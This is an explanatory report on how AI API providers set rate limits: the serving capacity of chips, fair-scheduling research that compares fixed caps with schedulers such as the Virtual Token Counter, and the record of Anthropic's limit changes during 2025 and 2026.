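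Nie and colleagues tested this on real chips. They derived a formula for the highest request rate a chip can sustain, given its memory and the mix of request lengths, and it came within 10% of the measured rate in each test. When they sent one chip 3 requests a second, about 89% of what it could complete, the queue usually held no more than five requests. At 5 requests a second, the queue grew steadily. With eight chips at 90% of their combined rate, it never exceeded 13 requests. They plotted no rates between 90% and 100%, where the textbook model's curve is steepest, so the tests are stronger evidence for the maximum sustainable rate than for the shape of the curve.

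The formula also gives the number of chips needed to keep some capacity spare. A service that receives 1,000 of the shorter requests per second needs about 295 of these chips at full use, about 330 at 90%, and about 370 at 80%. The provider pays for the extra chips all day to keep waits short in the busiest minutes. If total traffic still uses up the spare capacity, the provider has to reject requests with overload errors or let everyone wait.

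### From chips to tokens

Few providers publish how much traffic their machines can handle. The main exception is DeepSeek, which in early 2025 described a day of serving its V3 and R1 models, in an account that Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reprints. Between noon on 27 February and noon on 28 February, Beijing time, the service took in 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of them read from a cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. It used an average of 226.75 nodes, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips.

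A node averaged 14,800 tokens per second when generating output, or 73,700 when processing input, including cached text. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) gives the input rate without cached text as 32,206. At those rates, the day's new input would occupy about 96 nodes and its output about 131, for a total of 227. Output therefore took more than half the machines, although customers sent far more text than they received. An output token took about 2.2 times as much machine time as a new input token. AWS's weights of 5 to 15 for output from Claude models are much higher, so either the ratio is different for Claude or AWS considered something besides machine time.

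One node running DeepSeek's models could process 1.93 million new input tokens a minute or generate 888,000 output tokens. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's Start tier allows 2 million new input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute. If Opus needed as much computing per token as DeepSeek's models did, a single customer using both limits in full would occupy about one and a half nodes, or 12 chips. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip, those chips would cost $576 a day, which is more than the tier's monthly spend cap. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because Anthropic does not publish the size of Opus and newer chips are faster.

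By the same conversion, the invented provider would need about 4,100 H800 chips to read its 1 billion tokens a minute, and about 83,000 to read the full 20 billion a minute that its rate limits allow.

DeepSeek published figures on 1 December 2026 for a newer model, V4.1 Flash, running on Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports the rates, and the table lists them beside those from 2025.

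| | February 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | V3 and R1 | V4.1 Flash |
| Chip | Nvidia H800 | Huawei Ascend 950DT |
| New input per chip, per minute | 0.24 million tokens | 1.56 million tokens |
| All input per chip, per minute | 0.55 million tokens | 56 million tokens |
| Share of input from the cache | 56.3% | 97.2% |
| Conditions | Average over a day | Full load |

New input per chip rose about 6.5 times, and total input about a hundredfold. The chip accounts for only part of this increase. The newer model does less work per token, caching accounts for most of the remaining increase, and a rate at full load always exceeds a daily average. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950*, adds that the figures cover only two hours. The Ascend is also not the fastest chip available. According to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*,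 an unnamed rival in DeepSeek's own comparison earns 2.7 times as much revenue per chip, and 赵 suspects that the rival is Nvidia's B200 or GB200.

The same hardware processes far fewer tokens per second in live service than under ideal conditions. LMSYS found that an H800 node processed 62,713 input tokens per second in DeepSeek's own benchmark, about twice the live average. An outsider who estimates a provider's capacity by multiplying its chip count by a benchmark result could easily overestimate it by a factor of two.

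Capacity also depends on how quickly the provider wants to answer. A bigger batch produces more tokens in total, but each step takes longer, so each user's answer appears more slowly. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis has measured this for DeepSeek R1. Its *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* reports that Nvidia's B300 processes 1,779 tokens per second when each user receives 50 tokens per second, and 15,868 at its highest measured rate. *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982 and 2,965 for the older H200. The B300 therefore processes 1.8 times as many tokens as the H200 at 50 tokens per second per user, and more than five times as many at the highest rates. Software and number formats account for some of the difference, because each highest rate is the best result across all configurations tested. A provider short of machines can serve more tokens by letting answers slow down, without changing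 any published limit.

### What changes capacity besides new chips

Better software can multiply what the same chips produce. LMSYS, whose members develop a free program for running models, reproduced most of DeepSeek's performance on 96 Nvidia H100 chips in May 2025. It got up to five times the output of a simpler arrangement by processing input separately from generating output and spreading the model across many chips. The first token took two to five seconds to appear, which would be too slow for many chat products.

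The largest gains come when the starting point is poor. DeepSeek V4 ran badly on AMD's chips at release, and engineers had made it more than 100 times faster by the 26th day, according to SemiAnalysis. Improvements are smaller on a system that already works well. LMSYS (2026) moved some of V4.1 Flash's lookup tables from the chips into the host computer's ordinary memory, which left 36% more room for the stored results of customers' requests at about the same speed. DeepSeek's system also predicts several tokens ahead, and the model checks them together. Adjusting how many it checks raised throughput by 6% over always checking five.

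A provider can also serve more requests with the same chips by changing the model. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* explains that V4.1 Flash uses 8 billion to read input and 16 billion to generate output, because only half of its layers have to run on the input. According to DeepSeek's description of the model, which DeepInfra reprints, the results stored for each token take up about a quarter of the memory that V4 Flash needed and 1/437 of what the company's first model needed. Where memory is the bottleneck, using a quarter as much lets up to four times as many requests share a chip.

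Models that use only some of their parameters for each token are inefficient to serve when traffic is low. Different requests use different parts of the model, so the chips may have to fetch nearly all of it for a modest batch. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) concludes that such models need many more simultaneous users to become economical. A popular model can therefore produce more tokens per chip than an unpopular one of the same design, and a provider that keeps many old models running probably loses some capacity by dividing its traffic among them.

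Caching has changed the totals most. At a cache share of 56.3%, there are 2.3 input tokens in total for every new one, and at 97.2% there are about 36. DeepSeek keeps the cached results of chat conversations for up to seven days and those of agents (programs that carry out long tasks with a model) for up to three, using about 100 pebibytes of storage, or roughly 100,000 one-terabyte drives. Anthropic leaves cached text out of its input limits, which matches the actual computing work fairly closely but not perfectly, because cached text still takes up the chip's memory while the model writes its answer. A customer who sends 100,000 cached tokens with every question uses almost none of the input limit but may crowd other requests out of the batch.

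Finally, the capacity available to customers depends partly on how a provider chooses to divide its chips. DeepSeek used 278 nodes for customers at the busiest point of the day it described, 23% above the average. At night it moved nodes to research and training, according to Atlas Cloud's reprint. A company preparing a new model can leave its customers with less hardware even in the month it opens a data centre. DeepSeek can move nodes within hours, but a long training run might hold its chips for weeks.

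### Why demand can absorb the gains

Any of these improvements would allow higher limits if traffic stayed the same, but it rarely does. If a provider doubled its capacity in a year while its number of customers and the traffic from each both grew by 50%, total traffic would be 2.25 times as high, and the provider would have less capacity relative to traffic than before.

DeepSeek's own figures give a rough idea of how fast throughput has grown. In February 2025 its whole service for V3 and R1 handled about 0.78 trillion input and output tokens a day. 卜 reports in *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架* that by autumn 2026 a single cluster running V4.1 Flash was handling 155 trillion a day, about 200 times as much. Most of that was probably cached text. If the cached share was the 97.2% that DeepSeek measured in December, the cluster read at most 4.3 trillion new input tokens a day, compared with 266 billion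 for the whole service in 2025. That would be a rise of up to 16-fold in under two years, more than twice the 6.5-fold gain in new input per chip.

The improvements themselves cause some of this growth. When tokens become cheaper, customers use them for things that were too expensive before, such as agents that reread a long history at every step. Requests in DeepSeek's December figures averaged 98,000 input tokens. In 2025 the model had an average of about 5,000 tokens of context as it wrote each output token. The two measures differ, but the gap is so wide that requests have almost certainly become much longer, and longer requests need more memory.

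Limits also hide some demand. A customer who keeps reaching a limit would send more requests if they could, but the provider records only the accepted requests and a count of refusals, which retries inflate. When the provider raises the limit, *L* and *u* can both rise for the customers who contribute most to the total.

### What extra capacity leaves open

If the invented provider doubles its capacity to 2 billion tokens a minute and keeps its 20% margin, it can serve 1.6 billion at the peak instead of 800 million. All of the following policies satisfy the constraint.

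| What the provider does | Ordinary customers | Limit for each | Highest average use at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every limit | 10,000 | 4 million | 4% |
| Raises every limit tenfold | 10,000 | 20 million | 0.8% |
| Doubles the number of customers | 20,000 | 2 million | 4% |
| Reserves 40 million for each of 20 large companies | 10,000 | 2 million | 4% |
| Gives the new machines to subscribers or to training | 10,000 | 2 million | 4% |

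The tenfold rise may be quite safe, as long as the average customer's peak traffic no more than doubles, from 80,000 to 160,000 tokens a minute. Customers who never came near the old limit have no reason to send more because of a new one. Since safety depends on actual traffic, a provider whose customers use less than it expected can raise limits without buying more chips. It may also have to cut limits in a year when it bought thousands of chips, if traffic grew faster than capacity.

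New capacity allows a provider to raise its limits, but the provider still has to decide by how much and for whom. Anthropic, for example, had to choose how to divide the new capacity from the SpaceX chips between subscribers and API customers.

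## Experiments comparing fixed caps with fair scheduling

A provider can also accept everyone's requests into a queue and use a scheduler, the software that decides which request runs next, to divide its capacity without fixing each customer's maximum in advance. Researchers have compared this approach with fixed caps since 2024, mostly on small test servers but also on traffic from Microsoft and Meta.

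### The case against fixed caps

Sheng and colleagues, who started this line of work, object that a server with a cap on requests per minute (RPM) refuses customers who have reached their cap even when it is otherwise idle. Suppose ten customers share a server that can process 100 requests a minute. Caps of 10 each prevent overload, but when only two customers are active, 80% of the server's capacity goes unused even though both may have more requests to send. With caps of 50 each, two customers could use the full capacity, but three busy customers could overload the server.

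A work-conserving scheduler never leaves capacity idle while requests are waiting. A plain first-come-first-served queue meets this condition, but if one customer sends 10,000 requests at once, all later requests have to wait behind them. A fair system also needs isolation, which means that one customer's burst of requests does not slow down customers who stay within their share. Low caps provide isolation but waste capacity.

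Network engineers divide capacity with fair queueing. If n customers share a connection, each can have at least 1/n of it, and whatever one leaves unused goes to the others. On a server that handles 100 requests a minute, two active customers could send 50 each, and if a third joined, each could send about 33. Fair queueing is harder to apply to a model API because nobody knows how long an answer will be until the model has generated it, whereas a packet's size is known before it is sent. A chip's capacity also changes with the mix of requests, so there is no fixed total to divide.

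### How the Virtual Token Counter works

Sheng and colleagues' scheduler, the Virtual Token Counter (VTC), keeps a running total of the service each customer has received. It measures service as

W = w_p × n_p + w_q × n_q

where n_p is the number of input tokens processed, n_q is the number of output tokens generated, and the two weights reflect their relative cost. In the experiments an input token counted as 1 and an output token as 2, in line with OpenAI's prices.

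Whenever the batch has room, the scheduler takes the oldest request from the waiting customer with the lowest counter. It immediately adds an amount for the input to that customer's counter, then adds more for each output token as the model generates it, so it never has to predict an answer's length.

Suppose the server handles one request at a time. Customer A's requests have 100 input and 100 output tokens, so each counts as 300 units. Customer B's have 300 of each and count as 900. Both customers always have more requests waiting, and A goes first in a tie.

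| Request | Counters before (A, B) | Customer served | Counters after (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | A | 300, 0 |
| 2 | 300, 0 | B | 300, 900 |
| 3 | 300, 900 | A | 600, 900 |
| 4 | 600, 900 | A | 900, 900 |
| 5 | 900, 900 | A | 1,200, 900 |
| 6 | 1,200, 900 | B | 1,200, 1,800 |
| 7 | 1,200, 1,800 | A | 1,500, 1,800 |
| 8 | 1,500, 1,800 | A | 1,800, 1,800 |

A has completed six requests and B two, and both have received the same amount of service. If B now stops sending, A gets the whole server, and after ten more requests A's counter reaches 4,800. If B then returned with its counter still at 1,800, it would have the server to itself for the next four requests. To prevent this, VTC raises a returning customer's counter to the lowest value among the customers already waiting, here 4,800, so customers can't save up unused service for later.

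Sheng and colleagues proved a limit on how unequal the service can become. For any two customers, f and g, who both have requests waiting throughout a period,

|W_f − W_g| ≤ 2 × max(w_p × L, w_q × M)

where L is the longest input allowed and M is the number of tokens that fit in the batch at once. The limit is the same whether the two have been waiting for a minute or a day. On their main test server M was 10,000, so the difference could never exceed 40,000 units, the equivalent of 20,000 output tokens or roughly half a minute of the server's work. They also proved that any work-conserving scheduler that doesn't interrupt running requests can end up with a difference of at least w_q × M, half of VTC's limit. A provider could get a tighter limit by restricting each customer's share of the batch, but it would then sometimes leave memory idle.

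The method can also support usage tiers. The scheduler divides each addition to a customer's counter by the customer's weight, so a customer with a weight of 2 gets twice the service of one with a weight of 1 when both have requests waiting.

### Caps and the counter on the same server

To compare VTC with RPM caps, Sheng and colleagues ran Llama-2-7b, a small open model, on one Nvidia A10G chip. They took requests from the logs of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people try out different models, and treated each of 27 models on the site as a customer. Requests arrived at an average of 210 a minute for ten minutes, more than the chip could process, and a few customers sent far more requests than the rest. The average request had 136 input tokens and 256 output tokens.

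The service difference in the table measures how far customers fell behind the one who received the most service, excluding any gap that arose because they asked for less. Lower figures mean more equal service.

| Rule | Tokens per second | Average service difference | Largest service difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 777 | 434 | 760 |
| VTC | 779 | 252 | 368 |
| Cap of 5 RPM | 340 | 84 | 144 |
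| Cap of 20 RPM | 694 | 196 | 447 |
| Cap of 30 RPM | 747 | 309 | 694 |

The cap of 5 RPM gave the most equal service but cut throughput by more than half. Even if all 27 customers had used their full allowance, the server would have received only 135 requests a minute. At 30 RPM, throughput was within about 4% of VTC's, but service was much less equal. Despite the paper's criticism of caps, the cap of 20 RPM had a smaller average difference in service than VTC, though its maximum difference was larger and the server processed 11% fewer tokens. No cap in the table matched VTC's throughput, and those that came close had larger maximum differences.

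The server handled requests admitted under the cap in order of arrival, and this queue caused some of the unequal service. The experiment therefore doesn't test a cap combined with a fair scheduler.

Other runs tested isolation directly. One customer sent a steady 30 requests a minute, less than half the server's capacity, while another kept increasing its rate until it passed half of that capacity. Under VTC, the first customer's response times barely changed.

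### Whether tokens are the right thing to count

VTC equalises weighted tokens, which imperfectly measure both the provider's cost and the customer's benefit. *Equinox* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that many short requests and a few long ones can have the same total number of tokens but differ widely in waiting time, throughput and use of the chip. Two customers with equal counters may therefore receive quite different service.

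Their scheduler, also called Equinox, keeps two counters per customer. The first represents the customer's experience. For a customer of ordinary priority, each request adds

(input tokens + 4 × output tokens) ÷ (1 + 0.1 × (time waited + predicted processing time))

so a request that has waited longer adds less, and its sender's next turn comes sooner. The second counter represents the operator's interest and adds the request's predicted throughput multiplied by the predicted share of the chip in use. Equinox gives the first counter a weight of 0.7 and the second 0.3, adds them, and serves the customer with the lowest score.

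Unlike VTC, Equinox has to predict how long each answer will be. It sorts requests into three groups by expected length and uses a separate small model to predict the lengths in each group. This reduced the average error from 80 tokens to 33.

Wei and colleagues reported that Equinox had up to 1.3 times VTC's throughput, took up to 60% less time to produce the first token, and scored 13% higher on Jain's fairness index. The index equals 1 when all customers have the same value and 1/n when one of n customers has everything. The fairness result is weak evidence, because they applied the index to Equinox's own score, which VTC doesn't try to equalise. A better test used differences in weighted tokens, which are closer to VTC's own measure. On a synthetic workload, the average difference fell from 1,106 under VTC to 151 under Equinox, but only to 1,005 when Equinox used a single, less accurate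 prediction model. They compared Equinox with VTC and a first-come-first-served queue, but not with caps.

VTC's token counts also don't reflect whether waiting requests begin with the same text, so the server may miss chances to reuse cached work. *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2025) proposes a scheduler that groups such requests within a limit on unfairness, and reports up to 2.87 times VTC's throughput. The gain should matter most for uses such as coding agents, whose requests consist largely of repeated text.

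### Evidence from Microsoft and Meta

In *Ensuring Fair LLM Serving Amid Diverse Applications*, Khan, Jain and colleagues (2024) analysed a day of Microsoft Copilot traffic, covering millions of requests to 34 applications. About 27% of requests set off more than one call to a model. For instance, an application might split a user's question into parts, send them to several models and combine the results into a single answer. If the user reaches an RPM cap partway through, they get no answer, and the work already done is wasted. 99% of users sent fewer than 100 requests a minute, while the heaviest sent up to about 10,000.

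Khan and colleagues built a system called FairServe that refuses requests only when the server's memory is overloaded, and never in the middle of a multi-call task. It then chooses among the waiting requests much as VTC does, but measures service relative to what is normal for each application. When they replayed the Copilot traffic, 85% of multi-call tasks produced a final answer under an RPM cap, compared with all of them under FairServe. The server generated 183 output tokens a second with the cap, 263 with VTC and 268 with FairServe. VTC thus achieved nearly all of FairServe's gain in throughput over the cap, and FairServe's main advantage over VTC was how it decided whom to refuse.

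A company selling API access would find FairServe's approach harder to copy because it would usually need its customers to label which calls belong to the same task, whereas Microsoft already knows this for Copilot.

Meta, which uses language models to analyse posts and live video, has tested fixed and changing rates on live traffic. Its engineers used to set by hand the rate at which jobs went to the machines. *Cap-and-Track* (Novotny, Szeto and colleagues, 2026) describes replacement software that adjusts the rate according to how often the machines reject jobs. Every 15 seconds, the software raises the rate by 3% if the machines have rejected no more than 2% of attempts. Otherwise it lowers the rate, by 1% in mild cases and by as much as half in severe ones.

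Meta ran both systems on the same production traffic for one of its classifiers. The new system needed 39 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 68 for the old one. The difference of 29 chips overstates the effect of the moving rate alone, because five of them were a safety margin and the new system also capped the number of requests at each copy of the model. On the two busiest days, the lowest-priority jobs waited a median of 6.6 hours for the classifier under the new system, compared with half an hour under the old one.

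A replay on test machines tested the effect of the rate rule alone. With steady capacity, a rate fixed at the measured capacity completed 107 requests a second, almost as many as the moving rate's 108.5. When the researchers removed half the machines, the rest refused 49% of attempts at that fixed rate. A rate fixed at half of capacity suited the smaller system but left half the machines unused before and after the reduction. These rates applied to Meta's own jobs, not to paying customers, but a customer cap based on capacity can also become outdated when capacity changes.

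Novotny and colleagues also found good evidence for limiting how much work a server accepts. When they sent one chip about twice the load it could handle, with no limit, it stayed busy, but the number of requests completed on time fell to zero because it was processing requests whose senders had already given up. With a limit on the number of requests in progress, it completed work at a steady rate. A fair scheduler still needs a rule for refusing or holding back excess requests before they reach the machines.

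### Using both

Commercial providers can use a cap and a scheduler together. Cohere, which sells access to its own language models, describes doing so in *LLM Serving Fairness* (2026). Every request must first pass a rate limit, and Cohere also refuses requests early if the queue is too long to serve them on time. The scheduler then gives priority to customers on higher-priced tiers and takes turns among customers within each tier. Each customer has a small budget per turn, and each request uses some of it.

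Cohere counts every chat request equally against this budget, so a customer who sends 100,000-token prompts can still take far more machine time than one who sends short questions. Cohere acknowledges that this is not ideal. For models that convert text into numbers for search, where the input determines most of the computing work, it counts tokens instead. The system covers all of Cohere's API customers, but the company has published no measurements of its effect.

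Open-source software is moving the same way. *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (2026) describes how llm-d, a system for running models across many machines, holds requests in a central queue and admits them according to fairness and priority rules. This lets a request go to whichever machine has room instead of waiting behind the work already at one machine.

*Token Management in Multi-Tenant AI Inference Platforms* (Cunningham, 2026) tested admission control that lends out unused capacity. The server could process 16 requests at once. Two customers were guaranteed six slots each, and a third, with no guarantee, wanted ten. When all three were active, the system refused 47% of the third customer's requests, and at least 99% of the guaranteed customers' requests received their first token within 1.2 seconds. Without admission control, the 99th-percentile time to first token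 for the guaranteed customers rose above 19 seconds.

Cunningham did not test fixed caps. Caps of six, six and four places would also have protected the two guaranteed customers, but six places would have gone unused whenever one of them was inactive. His system gave those places to the third customer until the guaranteed customer returned.

Customers can also schedule their calls fairly under an API provider's cap. Kosorin, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Dispatch Control for Priority-Based, Multi-Tenant Workflows under Multi-Resource External Rate Limits*, considered a company that serves many clients through one API account. If one client's jobs use up the account's limit, the others' jobs fail too. Their software checks a shared count of requests and tokens before each call and postpones calls that would exceed a client's share. On a simulated API limited to 60 requests a second,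 it raised Jain's fairness index, measured against each group's intended share, from 0.60 to 0.89. The proportion of calls that ended in a 429 error fell from 23% to 4%, but throughput also fell by about 10%. A separate test added a limit of 12,000 tokens a second, which was reached before the request limit. The software still kept the intended order of priority, while methods that counted only requests served every priority equally.

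The method works only if the company knows the provider's limit and the limit doesn't change. Kosorin and colleagues note that an unannounced change makes the method's settings invalid.

### What caps do that schedulers don't

A fixed cap gives customers a number to plan around, although it doesn't guarantee that the capacity will be there. A fair share depends on how many others are waiting. If a provider can process 1 billion tokens a minute, 100 equally busy customers get 10 million each, but 1,000 get only 1 million each. A company that built its product on the larger share in a quiet month could lose most of it the next. Even Cunningham, who criticises ordinary rate limits, includes a class of service that reserves a fixed amount and never exceeds it, so that customers can predict their costs.

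A cap also limits the harm from a customer's mistakes. At the average lengths in Sheng and colleagues' workload, a customer with a cap of 5 RPM could process about 2,000 tokens a minute, while the whole server processed about 47,000. If nobody else was waiting, a program stuck in a loop overnight could therefore use more than twenty times as many tokens under a work-conserving scheduler as under that cap. The scheduler would allow this by design, and the customer would be billed for the tokens, up to any spend cap.

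The same property helps abusers. Sheng and colleagues designed VTC to contain, but not punish, a customer who floods the server, so that customer still gets an equal share when the server is busy and all the leftover capacity when it isn't. Khan and colleagues object that this wastes capacity on abusive users, and in their replay VTC used about 77,000 tokens serving them. They call users abusive if they send far more than is normal for an application, which includes some honest heavy users and misses fraudsters who keep to a normal amount.

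FairServe also has a weakness, because it enforces its limits only when the server is overloaded. Someone generating scam messages at night, when demand is low, would probably face no limit.

### From test servers to commercial services

Caps could waste much less capacity in a commercial service than in Sheng and colleagues' strictest test. In that test, the caps together allowed only 135 requests a minute while 210 were arriving, and throughput fell by more than half. With caps of 30 requests a minute each, which together allowed 810, it fell by about 4%. Commercial providers also oversubscribe, setting caps that add up to more than they can serve at once, and they can use idle machines to run batch jobs or train new models. Only the provider knows how often its machines are idle while customers are at their limits.

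The waste can be more serious when providers reserve fixed portions of their machines. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that this waste often makes strict separation between customers too expensive, and that many systems settle for looser separation that still prevents any customer from being starved of service.

The test workloads are also dated. Sheng and colleagues' requests averaged fewer than 400 tokens in total, while those in DeepSeek's December 2026 figures averaged 98,000 tokens of input alone. Longer requests and larger memories can make fair scheduling less exact. In another test on a bigger chip, the gap between two customers under VTC varied more when the server had memory for 65,000 tokens than when it had memory for 35,000. Wei and colleagues tested Equinox on up to eight chips and left extending it to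 several machines for later work. A large provider would have to keep each customer's counter up to date across thousands of chips.

Simulated customers also don't change their behaviour to suit the rules. Real ones might save large jobs for the night once they learned that capacity was idle then, or open a second account to get a second share when the service was crowded. The people in the Chatbot Arena and Copilot logs had no reason to do either, so replaying the logs under a new scheduler can't show how many customers would.

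## What the record of limit changes shows

Providers raise and cut their limits several times a year. The timing of each change, and which customers and products it affects, give some evidence of its cause, though causes often overlap. New machines should let a provider raise limits for many customers at once, soon after they start running. A surge in demand should lead to cuts, with the customers who pay least losing most. A provider that is competing for customers should raise limits close to a rival's launch and favour products that people can easily leave. A change aimed at abuse should mainly affect new accounts.

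### The increases of 6 May 2026

Anthropic was short of computing capacity in the spring of 2026. At its developer conference on 6 May, chief executive Dario Amodei said the company had planned for tenfold growth, but revenue and usage had grown 80-fold in the first quarter on an annualised basis. "That is the reason we have had difficulties with compute," he said (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, 2026). Despite the article's title, an annualised rate of 80 means that usage roughly tripled in the quarter, since tripling four times gives a factor of 81. Tenfold annual growth would have meant a factor of about 1.8, so by the end of March Anthropic had roughly 70% more usage than planned. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* described "aggressive rate caps" and a shift to usage-based pricing before the SpaceX deal.

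On the day of the conference, Anthropic announced its agreement for Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that Elon Musk's xAI had built and SpaceX now owned. Anthropic expected to have use of the 220,000 chips, or more than 300 megawatts of capacity, "within the month". The doubled five-hour limits for Claude Code and the higher API limits for Opus took effect that day, and Anthropic stopped lowering the limits of Pro and Max subscribers at peak hours.

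In October 2025, Anthropic's documentation listed limits of 30,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens per minute for Opus 4 models in tier 1, the lowest of its four numbered tiers. MindStudio's *Claude API Token Limits Just Jumped 10x*, a blog post from a company that sells software for building AI apps, gives the input limits for all four tiers before and after the May increase. Its old limit for tier 1 matches the October documentation, and ITPro's *Anthropic is increasing Claude Code usage limits* gives the same old and new input limits for that tier.

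| Tier | Input tokens per minute before | Input tokens per minute after | New limit as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 500,000 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 450,000 | 2 million | 4.4 |
| 3 | 800,000 | 5 million | 6.3 |
| 4 | 2 million | 10 million | 5 |

The output limit in tier 1 rose from 8,000 to 80,000. 9to5Google's *Claude Code is getting higher usage limits, doubled for most users* reported the tier 1 increases as 1,500% for input and 900% for output, but the exact figure for input is 1,567%.

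The amount of text that some customers could send rose by less than their token limit did. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier, splits the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than older models do, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. A tier 1 customer who had moved from an older Opus model to 4.7 could therefore send about 13 times as much text as before, not 16.7 times. A provider can also tighten a limit in practice by changing how a model splits text, without changing the number.

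### Why the limits rose more than the capacity

None of the multiples in the table measures the growth in Anthropic's capacity. If limits had simply followed capacity, all four tiers would have risen by the same factor.

A higher rate limit mostly lets a small customer spend the same money faster. In October 2025, a tier 1 customer could buy at most $100 of credit at a time. Opus 4.7 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so a customer using the old limits in full would have spent 35 cents a minute, and $100 would have lasted nearly five hours. At the new limits, the customer would have spent $4.50 a minute and run out of credit in 22 minutes. The extra load came mainly from customers whom the old limit had held back.

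The doubled five-hour limits worked in a similar way. Subscribers could do more in an afternoon but no more in a week, because Anthropic left the weekly limits unchanged that day. MindStudio attributes the choice to Anthropic's head of growth, who said that very few users were reaching their weekly limits, while a much larger share were reaching the five-hour limit.

The new limits also took effect before all the new hardware was available. Anthropic credited its "other recent compute deals" as well as the one with SpaceX, but much of that capacity was due later. Amazon was to supply nearly a gigawatt by the end of 2026, and the deal with Google and Broadcom would not begin to provide capacity until 2027. Anthropic may have had some spare machines on 6 May, or it may have accepted a few weeks of tighter capacity because it knew more chips were coming.

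The link between Colossus 1 and the API limits was probably indirect. Anthropic said the new capacity would directly benefit Pro and Max subscribers, and Amodei described its purpose the same way on stage, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). Serving subscribers from Memphis could have freed other machines for API customers. Cost may also have been a reason to loosen limits quickly. An analyst told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the deal could bring SpaceX $3 billion to $4 billion a year, and if Anthropic pays that whether or not it uses the chips, leaving them idle wastes money.

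New capacity is still the best explanation for the timing. Anthropic had a documented shortage, named the hardware that would relieve it, and raised limits on several products at once. The sizes of the increases are harder to explain. Tier 1 got the largest proportional increase, perhaps because its old limit was so low that a single long document could use up a minute's allowance, and perhaps because raising limits for customers with small budgets takes little capacity.

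### The June increase and the end of buying a higher tier

On 26 June 2026, Anthropic raised its API limits again. It gave its Sonnet and Haiku models the same limits as Opus and merged its numbered usage tiers into the current Start, Build and Scale. Most organisations moved to a higher tier, and none received lower limits. By November, the lowest published limit for Opus 4 models matched the limit that tier 2 had received in May.

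| Lowest published tier, Opus 4 models | October 2025 | 6 May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per minute | 30,000 | 500,000 | 2 million |
| Output tokens per minute | 8,000 | 80,000 | 400,000 |

The input limit thus rose about 67-fold in thirteen months, and the output limit 50-fold. Anthropic also changed how it counts output. In October 2025 it estimated the output of each request from max_tokens, then corrected the count when the answer was complete. A tier 1 customer who set max_tokens to 4,000 could use up the minute's allowance by starting two requests, even if both answers were one line long. Anthropic now ignores max_tokens when counting output, so the practical increase for such a customer was larger than 50-fold.

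However, a newcomer who starts in the Evaluation tier does not get these limits. Anthropic has also stopped letting customers move up a tier just by buying credits. Under the October 2025 rules, an organisation advanced as soon as its total credit purchases reached $40 for tier 2, $200 for tier 3 or $400 for tier 4. A fraudster could have reached the top numbered tier with two purchases, $100 and then $300.

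Concern about abuse explains this part of the record better than concern about capacity does. A provider worried only about its machines would have no reason to care whether a customer paid $400 in one afternoon or over three months. The low limits of the Evaluation tier also guard against abuse. Over the same year, the company greatly raised its limits for established customers and made it harder for new customers to get those higher limits.

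Anthropic gave no reason for the June increase, but at least three are plausible. Most of the SpaceX chips should have been running by then. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 four days later, and low limits on Sonnet would have slowed its adoption. Fable 5, the company's most capable public model, was also offline until 1 July, which may have left some machines free.

Some changes are hard to classify as increases or cuts. Anthropic used to apply a separate limit to requests with more than 200,000 input tokens. In October 2025 this limit was 1 million input tokens a minute. On 13 March 2026 Anthropic removed it and began counting these long requests toward the ordinary limit. A customer with an ordinary limit of 2 million tokens a minute could then use all of it for long requests, but a customer who had been using both allowances in full lost the separate one.

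### Claude Code's weekly limits

Anthropic introduced weekly limits for Claude Code in August 2025. It raised them by 50% on 13 May 2026, a week after the SpaceX announcement, as a promotion that would end on 13 July. It later extended the promotion to 19 July, 19 August, 31 August and finally 13 September. On 29 August it announced that the standard limit would rise permanently by 25% on 14 September, which would leave users with a lower limit than they had under the promotion. Reece (2026), who quotes the announcement in full, had to read it several times before realising that it was bad news.

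If the old standard limit is 100, the sequence is as follows.

| Period in 2026 | Weekly limit | Change from the period before |
|---|---|---|
| Until 12 May | 100 | |
| 13 May to 13 September | 150 | 50% higher |
| From 14 September | 125 | 17% lower |

The last figure is (150 − 125) ÷ 150, or 16.7%. Anthropic gave both percentages. As paddo (2026) points out in *The Raise That Is a Cut*, the 17% reduction was in the second post of the same thread, and press reports wrongly said that the company had deleted the original and admitted the cut later.

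When Anthropic doubled the five-hour limit on 6 May, it also reduced the number of five-hour windows a subscriber could fill before reaching the weekly limit. Suppose the old weekly limit filled ten windows. After the doubling, each window held twice as much, so the same weekly limit filled only five. The 50% increase in the weekly limit raised this to 7.5, and the September limit lowered it to 6.25. A subscriber who fills every window now gets more work done per week than before May, but reaches the weekly limit after fewer windows.

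Capacity and competition both help explain the May increase. Anthropic's head of growth had already said that weekly limits would be raised next, once the computing capacity was available. According to PixelMind AI's *Coding Freebie War*, a summary of a Business Insider report, OpenAI offered companies two free months of Codex just hours before the increase. A provider with enough computing capacity can raise limits within hours, so Anthropic may have planned the increase because of the new capacity and chosen the day in response to OpenAI's offer.

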